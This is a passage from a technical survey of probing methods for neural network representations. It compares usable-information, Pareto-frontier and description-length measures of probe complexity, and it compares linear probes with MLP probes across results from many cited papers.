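The other response is to change the definition of information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) measures only the information that a chosen family V of predictors can extract. It defines H_V(T|R) as the lowest cross-entropy that any member of V can achieve when predicting T from the activation R, and H_V(T) as the lowest it can achieve without the activation. The usable information is I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R). If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does for a reader who couldn't break the cipher. If V is the linear probes, an activation that holds only a and b has 0 bits of usable information about their XOR, and a later layer with a separate coordinate for the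 XOR has 1 bit.

A network can make a property more usable than it was in the text, which gives probing a purpose again. But the amount of usable information depends on V, the family of probes allowed. In the XOR example, the same activation has 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for MLPs with two hidden units, and both figures are correct. Widening the family can't reduce the usable information, as long as every family can make constant predictions. With no limit on the family, usable information equals mutual information, which is the same for all invertible layers, so the differences between layers that researchers want to study exist only for limited families.

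The theory doesn't determine where to set the limit. Hewitt and colleagues say researchers should choose the family for "theory-external reasons" and treat it as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. The advice to use the best probe still holds within the chosen family, because a badly trained linear probe underestimates what linear probes can extract. But that advice doesn't help researchers decide whether to use linear probes.

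Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, tried to avoid this choice. They acknowledged that the earlier analysis applied only with unlimited data, and called the restriction to linear probes arbitrary. They proposed limiting the number of training examples instead and measuring how much a probe can extract at each training set size. With only a few English examples of dependency labels, activations from BERT and similar models made predictions worse than using no activations at all, while fastText vectors improved them. With the full English data, the BERT-like model ALBERT did best.

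Unlike a single score, learning curves like these show how quickly information becomes available. But researchers still have to choose the probe's architecture and its starting assumptions about the weights, and with unlimited data the measure converges to the usable information for the chosen family of probes. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) instead reports how accuracy changes with the probe's complexity.

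## How is probe complexity measured and weighed against accuracy?

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues train many probes, from very simple to very complex, and plot their accuracy against their complexity. Saphra, a co-author, had criticised both simple and powerful probes.

They argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity is enough on its own for choosing a probe. Someone who always picks the most accurate probe is just building the best possible tagger, and learns more about the sentences than about the representation. But always picking the simplest probe leads to the conclusion that the best representation is one-hot, which records only the word's identity. A very simple probe can use little more than that, and it is often enough to guess the word's part of speech.

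### Rank, nuclear norm and shuffled labels

A linear probe for several labels computes their scores by multiplying the activation by a matrix W with one row per label. The rank of W is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A probe of rank r reduces the activation to r numbers and computes every score from those. To cap the rank at r, researchers replace W with two trained matrices, the first mapping the activation to r numbers and the second mapping those numbers to the scores.

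Rank can't exceed the number of labels. A probe that uses a single row of weights to predict a yes-or-no property has rank 1 unless all the weights are zero, so rank can't distinguish one such probe from another.

The nuclear norm is a smoother version of rank. Any matrix stretches its input by certain factors along perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The rank counts the singular values that are not zero, while the nuclear norm adds them up:

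‖W‖\* = σ₁ + σ₂ + …

A matrix with singular values 3 and 0.1 and one with singular values 3 and 3 both have rank 2, but their nuclear norms are 3.1 and 6. Pimentel and colleagues add λ‖W‖\* to the probe's training loss. A larger λ gives a probe with a smaller norm and usually a worse fit.

A probe's nuclear norm depends on the scale of the activations. If we double every coordinate of h, halving the probe's weights gives the same scores but also halves its nuclear norm. Comparing two networks by nuclear norm therefore only makes sense if their activations are of similar size.

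Neither measure applies to MLP probes, so Pimentel and colleagues measure how well these probes can memorise. They shuffle the labels of the training examples, retrain the probe with the same settings, and take its accuracy on the shuffled training data as its complexity. A probe that fits 90% of the shuffled labels has a complexity of 0.9. Hewitt and Liang's control task is similar, but it gives every occurrence of a word the same random label, so a probe can also do well on test data. Shuffling gives each occurrence its own label, so nothing the probe learns carries over to new examples.

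A second version shuffles the words of the text as well as the labels. Networks memorise labels more easily for structured inputs than for noise, so shuffling the words removes the advantage of real sentences. When the task was to find a sentence's whole grammatical tree, probes memorised much less from the scrambled text.

Large probes often memorise their training data. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained MLP probes with up to 1,024 hidden units per layer on tasks such as naming a country's capital. For 591 of these probes, the right answer was among the top ten predictions on at least 95% of training examples. For 426 of those 591, it was among the top ten on less than 10% of test examples.

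### The frontier and its hypervolume

A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose three probes have complexities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and accuracies of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.85. All three are on the frontier, because each more complex probe is also more accurate. A fourth probe with complexity 0.7 and accuracy 0.75 would not be, since the second probe is simpler and more accurate.

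To compare representations, Pimentel and colleagues turn each frontier into a single number, the Pareto hypervolume. With two criteria it is just an area. For every level of complexity, we take the best accuracy that any probe up to that level achieves, and then measure the area under the resulting staircase. If the scale ends at 1, the three probes give:

| Complexity | Best accuracy so far | Area |
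|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | no probe yet | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.180 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.320 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 |
| Total | | 0.585 |

Very different frontiers can have the same hypervolume. A representation with only one good probe, of complexity 0.35 and accuracy 0.90, also scores (1 − 0.35) × 0.90 = 0.585. Pimentel and colleagues therefore advise against publishing the hypervolume without the frontier.

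The result also depends on where the complexity scale ends. Memorisation accuracy can't exceed 1, but the nuclear norm has no upper limit, so they cut it off at 400 and divided the area by 400. Suppose probes reach an accuracy of 0.80 on one representation at norms of 100 and above, and 0.90 on another at norms of 200 and above. With a cut-off of 400, the first representation scores higher, at 0.60 to 0.45. With a cut-off of 2,000, the second scores higher, at 0.81 to 0.76. The order changes at a cut-off of 1,000, and nothing about the representations makes one cut-off more correct than another.

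### Word vectors against BERT

In Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish, Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with three representations that ignore context: fastText, one-hot vectors, and a fixed random vector for each word. For English they also tested ALBERT and RoBERTa, which are relatives of BERT. The first two tasks were to label a word's part of speech and to label the grammatical relation between two given words.

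For each combination of language, representation and task, they trained 100 linear probes, half with a nuclear-norm penalty of varying strength and half with a limit on rank. They also trained 50 MLPs, randomly choosing zero to five hidden layers (zero makes the probe linear), 32 to 1,024 units per layer, and dropout of up to 50%.

BERT again did badly on parts of speech. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, either one-hot or fastText vectors gave a more accurate probe than BERT at every nuclear norm. One-hot vectors were best for the simplest probes. In English, the frontier was one-hot vectors at the simple end and ALBERT at the complex end.

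They again blamed the task. Without a probe, a lookup table that gives each word its most common tag in the training data was right for 72% to 87% of words, depending on the language. A similar table for relations between words scored 58% to 68%. They called such tasks "toyish" and switched to full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the word that each word in the sentence depends on. Their probe passed each word's vector through two MLPs, one for the word's role as a possible head and one for its role as a dependent, and scored every pair of words with a bilinear function.

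The order then changed in four of the five languages. The hypervolumes below use the nuclear norm for parts of speech and shuffled labels for parsing, so they are comparable only within a task:

| Language | Part of speech: BERT | fastText | One-hot | Parsing: BERT | fastText | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| English | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
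| Finnish | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Marathi | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Turkish | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Most of BERT's lead in parsing comes from the harder task rather than the change of measure, since with shuffled labels BERT and fastText were within 0.02 of each other on parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Marathi is the exception, with fastText slightly ahead. This may be partly because the Marathi treebank is very small, and even a modest probe can memorise a small training set and will then count as complex.

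There is more reason to doubt the result for one-hot vectors. Pimentel and colleagues kept every other representation fixed but trained the one-hot vectors together with the probe. The nuclear norm measures only W, so it didn't count anything those vectors learned. The fixed random vectors are a useful comparison because they also record only the word's identity. On Basque parts of speech, with nuclear norm as the complexity measure, one-hot vectors scored 0.84 and random vectors 0.58. With memorisation, which includes everything the probe trains, one-hot vectors scored 0.57 and random vectors 0.63. So one-hot vectors probably did well with "simple" probes partly because the nuclear norm left out some of the training. FastText's vectors were fixed, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

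How well a probe memorises shuffled labels also depends on the representation, so memorisation is not a neutral measure of complexity. A word has the same fastText vector wherever it occurs, so no probe can fit different shuffled labels for two of its occurrences. BERT gives each occurrence its own activation, which makes the occurrences easier to tell apart. The same MLP can therefore count as more complex on BERT than on fastText. BERT led in parsing despite this disadvantage.

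### Counting bits

Description length measures both a probe's accuracy and its complexity in bits. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If there are K possible labels and she doesn't use the activations, sending n labels takes n log₂ K bits. If both have a probe that assigns probability q to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ q bits, so the total for all the labels is the probe's total cross-entropy. Bob doesn't start with the probe, however, so the description length also includes the bits Alice needs to communicate it to him.

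She can pay in either of two ways. With the variational code, she sends the probe's weights. She and Bob agree beforehand on a prior α, a probability distribution over possible weights, and training produces a second distribution β that shows how precisely each weight needs to be set. The total cost is

KL(β‖α) + the average cost of the labels for weights drawn from β

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A weight that can stay as vague as the prior costs nothing, so training can remove units that the probe doesn't need.

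With the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks and never sends the probe's weights. She sends the first block uncompressed, and then she and the receiver each train the same probe on it, using the same starting weights and procedure. She uses this probe to encode the next block, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. The first 100 take 100 bits. If the next 300 take 0.5 bits each with the probe trained on the first 100, and the last 600 take 0.2 bits each with the probe trained on the first 400, the total is 100 + 150 + 120 = 370 bits. With a representation that is harder to learn from, the later blocks might take 0.9 and 0.6 bits per label, for a total of 730 bits. The final probes could still be equally accurate after training on all the data.

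The online code needs only the probe's predicted probabilities, so its codelengths can be compared across linear probes, MLPs and any other probe that outputs probabilities. Unlike mutual information, the codelength also differs between an activation and an encrypted copy of it, because the labels would take more bits to encode from the copy.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with the largest of their MLPs, which had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 is ELMo's word-vector layer, before any use of context:

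| ELMo layer | Tags | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real | 93.7 | 163 | 173 |
| 0 | Random | 96.3 | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | Real | 97.5 | 85 | 96 |
| 1 | Random | 91.9 | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | Real | 97.3 | 103 | 115 |
| 2 | Random | 89.4 | 612 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet encoding the random tags took far more bits. A probe must learn thousands of separate facts to memorise the random tags, while the real tags follow patterns that a small probe can express. At layer 1, the variational code cut the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but kept 272 and 260 for the random ones.

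Measuring code length addresses much of the worry about memorisation without tuning the probe's size. Across ten MLP designs, layer 0 accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The random seed also changed which of layers 1 and 2 had higher accuracy, but did not change their ranking by code length.

Description length also separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy did. When ELMo's upper layers were replaced by random matrices, layer 1 accuracy on another part-of-speech dataset fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. The one exception among the seven tasks tested was coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), where the variational code for layer 2 was slightly longer for the trained network (56.8 kilobits) than for the untrained one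 (54.3).

More recent work still uses the online code. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies it to features of speech sounds. To compare languages with datasets of different sizes, it divides the number of bits needed to encode the labels without a probe by the description length. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) uses the online code on a time series model and adds a control task. A suitable probe should shorten the code for the real property but not for the control labels.

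Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, measure complexity more crudely, as the number of bits needed to send the probe's parameters. This lets them plot MLPs on the same axis as subnetwork probes, which switch off parts of the network itself. Each on-off choice takes 1 bit. An MLP weight is a real number, so the bits it needs depend on its precision, and they draw the MLP's curve twice, at 1 and at 32 bits per weight. Their smallest subnetwork probe uses 72 bits, one for each of 72 weight matrices in BERT. This count excludes the trained classifier on top, which has thousands of weights for part-of-speech tagging.

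### How the amount of data changes the answer

Description length depends on the number of labels to encode. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, measured it for ELMo's three layers at different dataset sizes. With 461 examples, layer 0 had the shortest code for part-of-speech labels. With 474,838, layer 1 had by far the shortest code and layer 0 had the longest. Each ranking is correct for its own dataset. Dividing by the code length without a probe doesn't remove the dependence on dataset size, because probes improve with more data and later labels take fewer bits to encode.

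Whitney and colleagues suggest fixing a target instead. We choose a loss ε that counts as solving the task, and for each training set size add up only the part of the probe's expected loss that lies above ε:

surplus description length = Σ max(0, expected loss after i examples − ε)

Once the probe reaches the target ε, more data adds nothing to the surplus. If it never does, the result is reported as a lower bound. With ε set to 0.1, all three layers gave only lower bounds on 461 examples. On the full data, layer 1 needed 2,765 nats of surplus and layer 2 needed 7,070 (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while layer 0 still hadn't reached the target. The researcher has to choose ε, but doing so makes explicit what counts as success.

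Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use a similar correction to study the fine-tuning of language models. They take the length of the online code and subtract the length the final model would need to encode the same number of new labels. With purely random labels the difference is close to zero, because the model has learned nothing that generalises to new labels. The online code is long in that case because the labels are noise.

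### What the measures have in common, and where they differ

Pimentel and colleagues point out that complexity can be a property of a family of probes or of a single trained probe. A large MLP trained on a simple property may learn a nearly linear function. It would still count as complex under label shuffling, since the same architecture can memorise a great deal, but as simple under the variational code, because training would have removed most of its units.

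A probe's capacity, which is what it could compute with the right weights, differs from its bias, which is what training tends to find. Limiting the rank to 10 reduces capacity, since no amount of data will produce a probe of rank 11. A nuclear-norm penalty changes only the bias, because it makes matrices with a large nuclear norm less likely but doesn't rule any out. A finding about one kind of limit may not hold for the other.

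Any measure that scores the complexity of a probe's weights also depends on a prior, even if it is unstated. Under a prior p(W), encoding the weights W takes about −log₂ p(W) bits plus a constant for precision, so changing the prior changes which probes count as simple. Pimentel and colleagues warn that one can "hack" the prior to favour almost any probe. The online code has no explicit prior over weights, but the starting weights and training procedure act as an implicit one.

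Their own example of a prior contains a mistake. They define p(W) ∝ exp(−(λ/2)‖W‖\*²) and equate it with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. A Gaussian's exponent contains the sum of the squared weights, which is the square of a different norm, the Frobenius norm:

‖W‖\_F² = the sum of all Wᵢⱼ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + …

The 2×2 identity matrix has two singular values of 1. Its squared nuclear norm is (1 + 1)² = 4, but its squared weights add up to 1 + 1 = 2. The two are equal only when a matrix has at most one nonzero singular value, so the claimed equivalence holds for the Frobenius norm but not for the nuclear norm.

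The difference matters because a Gaussian prior doesn't favour low rank. A matrix with a single nonzero singular value of √2 has the same squared Frobenius norm as the 2×2 identity matrix, so the Gaussian gives both the same density. The nuclear norm penalises the rank-1 matrix less (1.41 versus 2). The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, because their loss included the nuclear norm directly.

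### Which point on the curve to believe

*Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova et al., 2021) presents Probe-Ably, a tool that automates this kind of experiment. It trains probes over a range of complexities, generates a control task if the user has none, and plots both accuracy and selectivity against complexity. It measures complexity by the nuclear norm for linear probes and by the number of parameters for MLPs, so it plots the two kinds of probe separately.

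Ferreira and colleagues advise users to compare the trends of two representations over the whole range, and to distrust high accuracy where selectivity is falling. They also recommend comparing representations with the same number of dimensions, because one with fewer dimensions may reach its best accuracy with a simpler probe and so look better than it is.

If one representation's curve is above the other's everywhere, we can rank them without choosing a particular complexity. This may be common. Belinkov mentions a few studies in which more complex probes were more accurate but ranked the representations in much the same order. When the curves cross, as they did for one-hot vectors and ALBERT in English, the ranking depends on the complexity we choose.

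Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, choose between types of probe by comparing their evidence. The evidence for a type is the probability of the observed labels averaged over all probes of that type, weighted by a prior. This balances fit against flexibility, as we can see by labelling the four corners of a square with two classes. Linear probes can produce 14 of the 16 possible two-class labellings. If the prior is spread evenly over those, each has a probability of 1/14. An MLP that can produce all 16, with an equally even prior, gives each 1/16. The linear probe therefore has higher evidence for any of the 14 labellings, because the MLP also assigns probability to XOR and its opposite. For those two labellings, the MLP has higher evidence, at 1/16 compared with 0 for the linear probe.

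Immer and colleagues compared linear probes with MLPs of one or two hidden layers on 28 tasks. For properties of words and word pairs, an MLP usually had the highest model evidence, except on random vectors, where a linear probe that always predicted the most common label was enough. For two of the four sentence tasks, a linear probe always had the highest evidence. FastText still beat BERT on every word-level task in Turkish, so the earlier result doesn't depend entirely on how Pimentel and colleagues measured complexity.

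They consider it an advantage that their method, unlike *Pareto Probing*, needs no complexity measure. But it needs a set of candidate probes and priors, which has much the same effect as a complexity measure. The model evidence also shows which combination of representation and probe best explains the labels, which is a different question from what the network has computed. In their later work on attention heads, Pimentel and colleagues described the Pareto approach as a compromise. They instead set the balance between complexity and accuracy by copying the form of the component that reads the activation.

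The XOR example shows why such an outside reason is necessary. If we measure complexity by how well a probe can fit shuffled labels, there is no tradeoff between complexity and accuracy. With only four distinct activations and many examples of each, neither a linear probe nor a small MLP can fit much more than half of the shuffled labels. By this measure, the MLP is about as simple as the linear probe, and it is more accurate. The curve would look the same whether or not the network had compared the two bits.

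## How much more do multilayer probes find?

On the same activations, linear and MLP probes usually differ by a few points at most, and with small training sets the MLP often does worse. The gap is much larger when the label is a nonlinear combination of features that a linear probe could read one at a time.

### Ten properties of sentences

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, compared the two kinds of probe on networks that turn a sentence into a single vector. For each of ten properties they built a training set of 100,000 sentences, and they tuned the MLP's size, dropout and weight penalty on separate validation data. Nine of the properties gave these results for a network that had learned to translate English into French:

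| Property | Linear probe (%) | MLP (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence (six ranges) | 79.3 | 80.1 | 0.8 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 80.5 | 81.9 | 1.4 |
| Tense of the main verb | 87.8 | 89.5 | 1.7 |
| Singular or plural subject | 88.1 | 90.3 | 2.2 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped or not | 71.2 | 73.7 | 2.5 |
| Singular or plural object | 86.3 | 89.1 | 2.8 |
| One noun or verb replaced or not | 69.9 | 73.2 | 3.3 |
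| Two clauses swapped or not | 71.8 | 75.4 | 3.6 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 45.7 | 51.7 | 6.0 |

The MLP scored higher than the linear probe on every row, but by more than 3 points only on the last three. Conneau and colleagues concluded that a linear probe can extract most of these properties, and noted that the last three arguably require the most nuanced knowledge of language.

The linear probe was consistently better on the tenth task, which was to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. This is probably because the MLPs had at most 200 hidden units, so they had to compute all 1,000 scores from at most 200 numbers, while the linear probe could use every coordinate of the vector. An MLP can reproduce every linear probe only if its hidden layer is wide enough, so when there are many labels, a small MLP is in some ways less expressive than a linear probe.

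### The effect of training data

In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026) asked whether language models represent the mistakes that students are likely to make in mathematics, such as rounding down instead of up. They probed six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and each model read the questions both with and without an answer option, which gives 12 comparisons. They then repeated the experiment on a larger dataset, where the label was the mathematical concept behind the question. Their main measure was macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones:

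| Label | Examples | Linear probe | MLP minus linear | MLP ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 misconceptions | 565 | 0.308 to 0.389 | −0.024 to +0.012 | 1 of 12 |
| 25 concepts | 15,384 | 0.729 to 0.797 | +0.007 to +0.032 | 12 of 12 |

We would expect this if MLPs need more data, but the two datasets also have different labels. Kavuri and colleagues trained every MLP for 20 passes over the data, so the MLPs got roughly 25 times as many weight updates on the larger dataset. That dataset is also effectively smaller than its 15,384 examples suggest, because they come from 3,846 questions, each paired with four wrong answers. The four examples from a question have the same label and, when the model read only the question, the same activation.

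Results on other small datasets are similar. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested probes for bias in 72 settings across six models, with 300 examples for each comparison. The linear probe beat the MLP by a median of 0.015 AUROC. The MLP was better by more than 0.005 in only four settings. Three of these involved BERT, whose linear probes had fallen furthest below what the paper's theory predicted. The paper recommends trying a nonlinear probe only where the linear probe falls short of that prediction.

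*Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) studied how four audio-language models represent the way something is said, rather than the words. Across 19 layers, the MLP probe ranged from 4.1 points worse than the linear probe to 0.4 points better.

### When the MLP falls far behind

In essay scoring, linear probes had a much bigger lead. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict human scores for student essays. The essays answered eight writing prompts, and the probes were trained on seven and tested on the eighth. On Qwen3-8B, agreement with the human scores (1 is perfect and 0 is chance) averaged 0.654 for linear probes and 0.554 for MLPs. Linear probes also led on two other models, by 0.652 to 0.587 and 0.631 to 0.500. On Qwen3-8B, the MLP nearly matched the linear probe on the overall score (0.689 against 0.709), but its agreement was only about half as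 high on organisation (0.296 against 0.590).

Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models encode essay quality linearly, but it is weak evidence. Their MLP could have reproduced the best linear rule, but training produced a rule that transferred less well to a new writing prompt. They had taken most of the MLP's settings from earlier work on other data. A better MLP might still find nonlinear information about essay quality in the activations.

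Training can also go wrong in isolated cases. In one setting in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), an MLP for detecting hallucinations had an AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.893 for a linear probe, though the two were close in most other settings. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) found that an MLP did worse than a linear probe even on word counts, which involve no network activations.

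Most of these recent papers use linear probes for their main results and add an MLP as a check, often with a single fixed configuration. This makes it more likely that the MLP will barely beat the linear probe or do worse. Conneau and colleagues had far more data and tuned their MLPs, and theirs was the comparison in which the MLP did better on nearly every task.

### Labels that combine several features

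The largest gap comes from a network that forecasts time series, such as electricity use. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, Kim and Kim (2026) studied PatchTST, which cuts a series into patches of 16 consecutive values and turns each patch into a vector with a linear map. In one task, the probes predicted which quarter of the range of variances a patch belonged to. On the patch's vector, before any layer had processed it, the linear probe scored 38.9% on one dataset and the MLP scored 99.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. Both probes had the same training procedure and number of steps, so tuning probably doesn't explain the gap.

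A patch of two values shows why the linear probe fails. Let z be the first value minus the second. The variance is z²/4, so it is high when z is far from zero in either direction. In a linear probe, each label's score is a linear function of z. Suppose "high variance" has the top score at both z = 5 and z = −5. Its lead over any other label is also linear in z and is positive at both points, so it is positive everywhere between them, including at z = 0, where the variance is zero. An MLP needs only two hidden units to avoid this problem, since ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|.

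For patches of 16 values, a linear probe read the sign of z, which shows whether the series rises or falls, with 99.6% accuracy. Kim and Kim point out that PatchTST's first vector preserves all 16 values, so the MLP can recover them and calculate the variance itself. The near-perfect score is therefore not evidence that the network had calculated anything.

The same geometry may explain a result from Conneau and colleagues. When they represented a sentence by the average of its word vectors, the linear probe identified the sentence's length range 54.8% of the time and the MLP 66.6%. An average over many words tends to lie close to the overall mean, while an average over a few words can lie far from it in any direction. Length then depends partly on distance from the overall mean, which a linear probe cannot measure.

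Tree depth is another label of this kind, because it is the length of the longest branch. A maximum is not a linear function, but an MLP can compute it, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Even if a network stored the length of every branch separately, a linear probe could not reliably pick out the longest. The MLP's biggest lead in these experiments was on tree depth, where it scored 59.6% against the linear probe's 46.4%. The network being probed had learned to write out the grammatical tree of a sentence, so it must have held a good deal of information about the tree, but that task does not obviously require storing the depth as a separate number. MLPs also had a clear lead on Hewitt and Liang's dependency edges, which likewise depend on how words combine.

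Large gaps between linear and MLP probes tend to occur on labels that the MLP could have computed itself from simpler features, and it is hardest to credit the network with computing those labels. If the two probes score about the same, we can use the linear one and lose little.

An MLP can also score high because the test is too easy. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested six language models on tasks such as naming the colour of an object. The MLP put the right colour among its top ten answers for 82% to 88% of new objects, but it did at least as well on control labels, at 88% to 99%. There were probably so few colours that ten guesses covered most of them. Without the control task, the MLP's scores would have counted as a success on all six models.

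In five of that paper's 72 combinations of model and task, only the MLP could recover the answer. But the paper compared the MLP with the model's own output layer, applied to earlier activations, and a version of that layer with adjusted scales and offsets. Neither is a linear probe trained for the task, so the MLP's advantage may have come from its training rather than its hidden layer.

### Whether the conclusions change

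A more accurate probe doesn't always lead to a different conclusion. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, gave models written instructions such as "turn to the right by 90 degrees" and probed for the direction the reader would then be facing. MLPs were more accurate than linear probes, but both were more accurate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was also trained on images, than on LLaMA2-7B. With both kinds of probe, accuracy on Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose up to layer 20 and then fell.

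Yang and colleagues don't report how much accuracy the MLPs gained. That would be useful to know for this task because the final direction is the sum of all the turns, modulo 360 degrees, and an MLP that can read the individual turns could do some of the addition itself.

Switching from a linear probe to an MLP can change the gap between two methods without changing their ranking. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) measured how much information probes could recover from image classifiers after attempts to make them forget part of their training data. Such methods are usually compared with a network retrained without that data. The linear probe scored 83.3% on the retrained network and 88.1% on one treated with a method called BU. The MLP scored 86.7% and 87.1%. Both probes recovered more from the BU network, but the gap shrank from 4.8 points to 0.4 with the MLP.

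Linear and MLP probes can also show different trends across layers, but the trends were mostly similar in Li and Subramani's study of 25 language models. Both probes were less accurate at identifying a word's dictionary form in later layers, and the MLP was slightly more accurate than the linear probe at most depths. Li and Subramani describe this information as increasingly nonlinear with depth, but if that were the whole explanation, the MLP's accuracy should have fallen much less than the linear probe's. Their MLPs had only 64 hidden units, which may have been too few for a task with so many possible answers.

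*Refit the Probe* (2026) found that the advantage of an MLP probe over a linear one depended on the layer. It trained small networks on tasks that require keeping track of a changing state, such as matching brackets. The MLP improved on the linear probe by at most 0.75 points at the layers where the state became readable, but by about 6 points at the first layer of one network. The paper suggests that early layers encode the state partly nonlinearly and that deeper layers make it linear. Alternatively, the early layers might hold only the information needed to compute the state, and the MLP might do the computation itself.

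In PatchTST, the two probes give completely different pictures. Each layer consists of attention, which moves information between patches, and a feed-forward network, which processes each patch separately and nonlinearly. Kim and Kim measured accuracy on the first vector and then how much it changed across the first feed-forward network. These are their results for one dataset, ETTm1 (accuracy in percent, changes in points):

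| Property of the patch | Linear, first vector | Linear, change | MLP, first vector | MLP, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 38.9 | +34.5 | 99.0 | −0.2 |
| Average squared step between values | 42.1 | +10.6 | 98.6 | −0.2 |
| Spread of power over frequencies | 30.2 | +33.2 | 98.5 | −0.3 |
| Rising or falling | 99.6 | −0.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The MLP probe indicates no change in this layer because it could already extract the information from the first vector. The linear probe shows that the feed-forward network puts three of the four properties into a form that a linear function can read. It also reveals differences between datasets that the MLP probe does not. On another dataset, ETTh1, the MLP probe again scored above 90% on the first vector for all three properties, but the linear probe gained only 2.9 to 5.4 points at the feed-forward network.

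For PatchTST, there is good reason to prefer the linear probes' results, because the network's forecast is a linear function of its final activations. A control task with random labels would not have settled which kind of probe to prefer. Kim and Kim ran one for the linear probes, but they gave each patch its own random label, so, as they point out, accuracy was bound to stay at chance.

The linear probe's results also depend on how long it trains. On a weather dataset, after 1,000 training steps, attention appeared to contribute more than the feed-forward network to making variance readable. From 5,000 to 80,000 steps, the feed-forward network appeared to contribute more.

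## What lies between a linear probe and a deep one?

When an MLP probe beats a linear one, we know that the label depends nonlinearly on the activation, but not what form that dependence takes. Several families of probes between the two each allow only one kind of nonlinear function, so a good fit supports a more specific hypothesis about how the network stores the property.

### Low-rank and bilinear probes

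A linear probe of rank r, whose scores are L(Rh) + c for two matrices L and R, is less expressive than an ordinary linear probe. The hypothesis behind it is that everything relevant to the labels lies in an r-dimensional subspace. With r = 10, Hewitt and Liang's probe reduced each word's ELMo representation to ten numbers and still chose among 45 part-of-speech tags with 97.0% accuracy, only 0.2 points below their default linear probe.

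For a relation between two words, a linear probe on both activations would compute u·hᵢ + v·hⱼ. This can't work well, because the word j with the highest score is the same whichever word i we ask about. The bilinear probe that Hewitt and Liang used for dependency edges multiplies the activations instead:

hᵢᵀAhⱼ = (Aᵀhᵢ)·hⱼ

Once we fix the first word, Aᵀhᵢ is the weight vector of a linear probe on the second. The hypothesis is that each word's activation determines a flat boundary, with the words that have the given relation to it on one side. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) uses one matrix per relation and applies a softmax to the scores. If such a probe is accurate, words related to the target in different ways should lie in different regions with flat boundaries.

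*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) applies bilinear probes to the "reversal curse", in which a language model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". In models without this problem, the probes' precision rose sharply in layers 6 to 9. A bilinear encoding would help with reversal because hᵢᵀAhⱼ = hⱼᵀAᵀhᵢ, so transposing the matrix for "is the parent of" gives a matrix for "is the child of".

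### Distances in a syntax tree

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole grammatical trees in the activations. Their structural probe learns a matrix B and measures the distance between two words as

d(hᵢ, hⱼ) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

Training makes the square of this distance match the number of steps between the words in the sentence's dependency tree. A minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance, then gives the predicted tree. Hewitt and Manning hypothesized that some subspace of the activations has the geometry of the tree, and they found one for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines.

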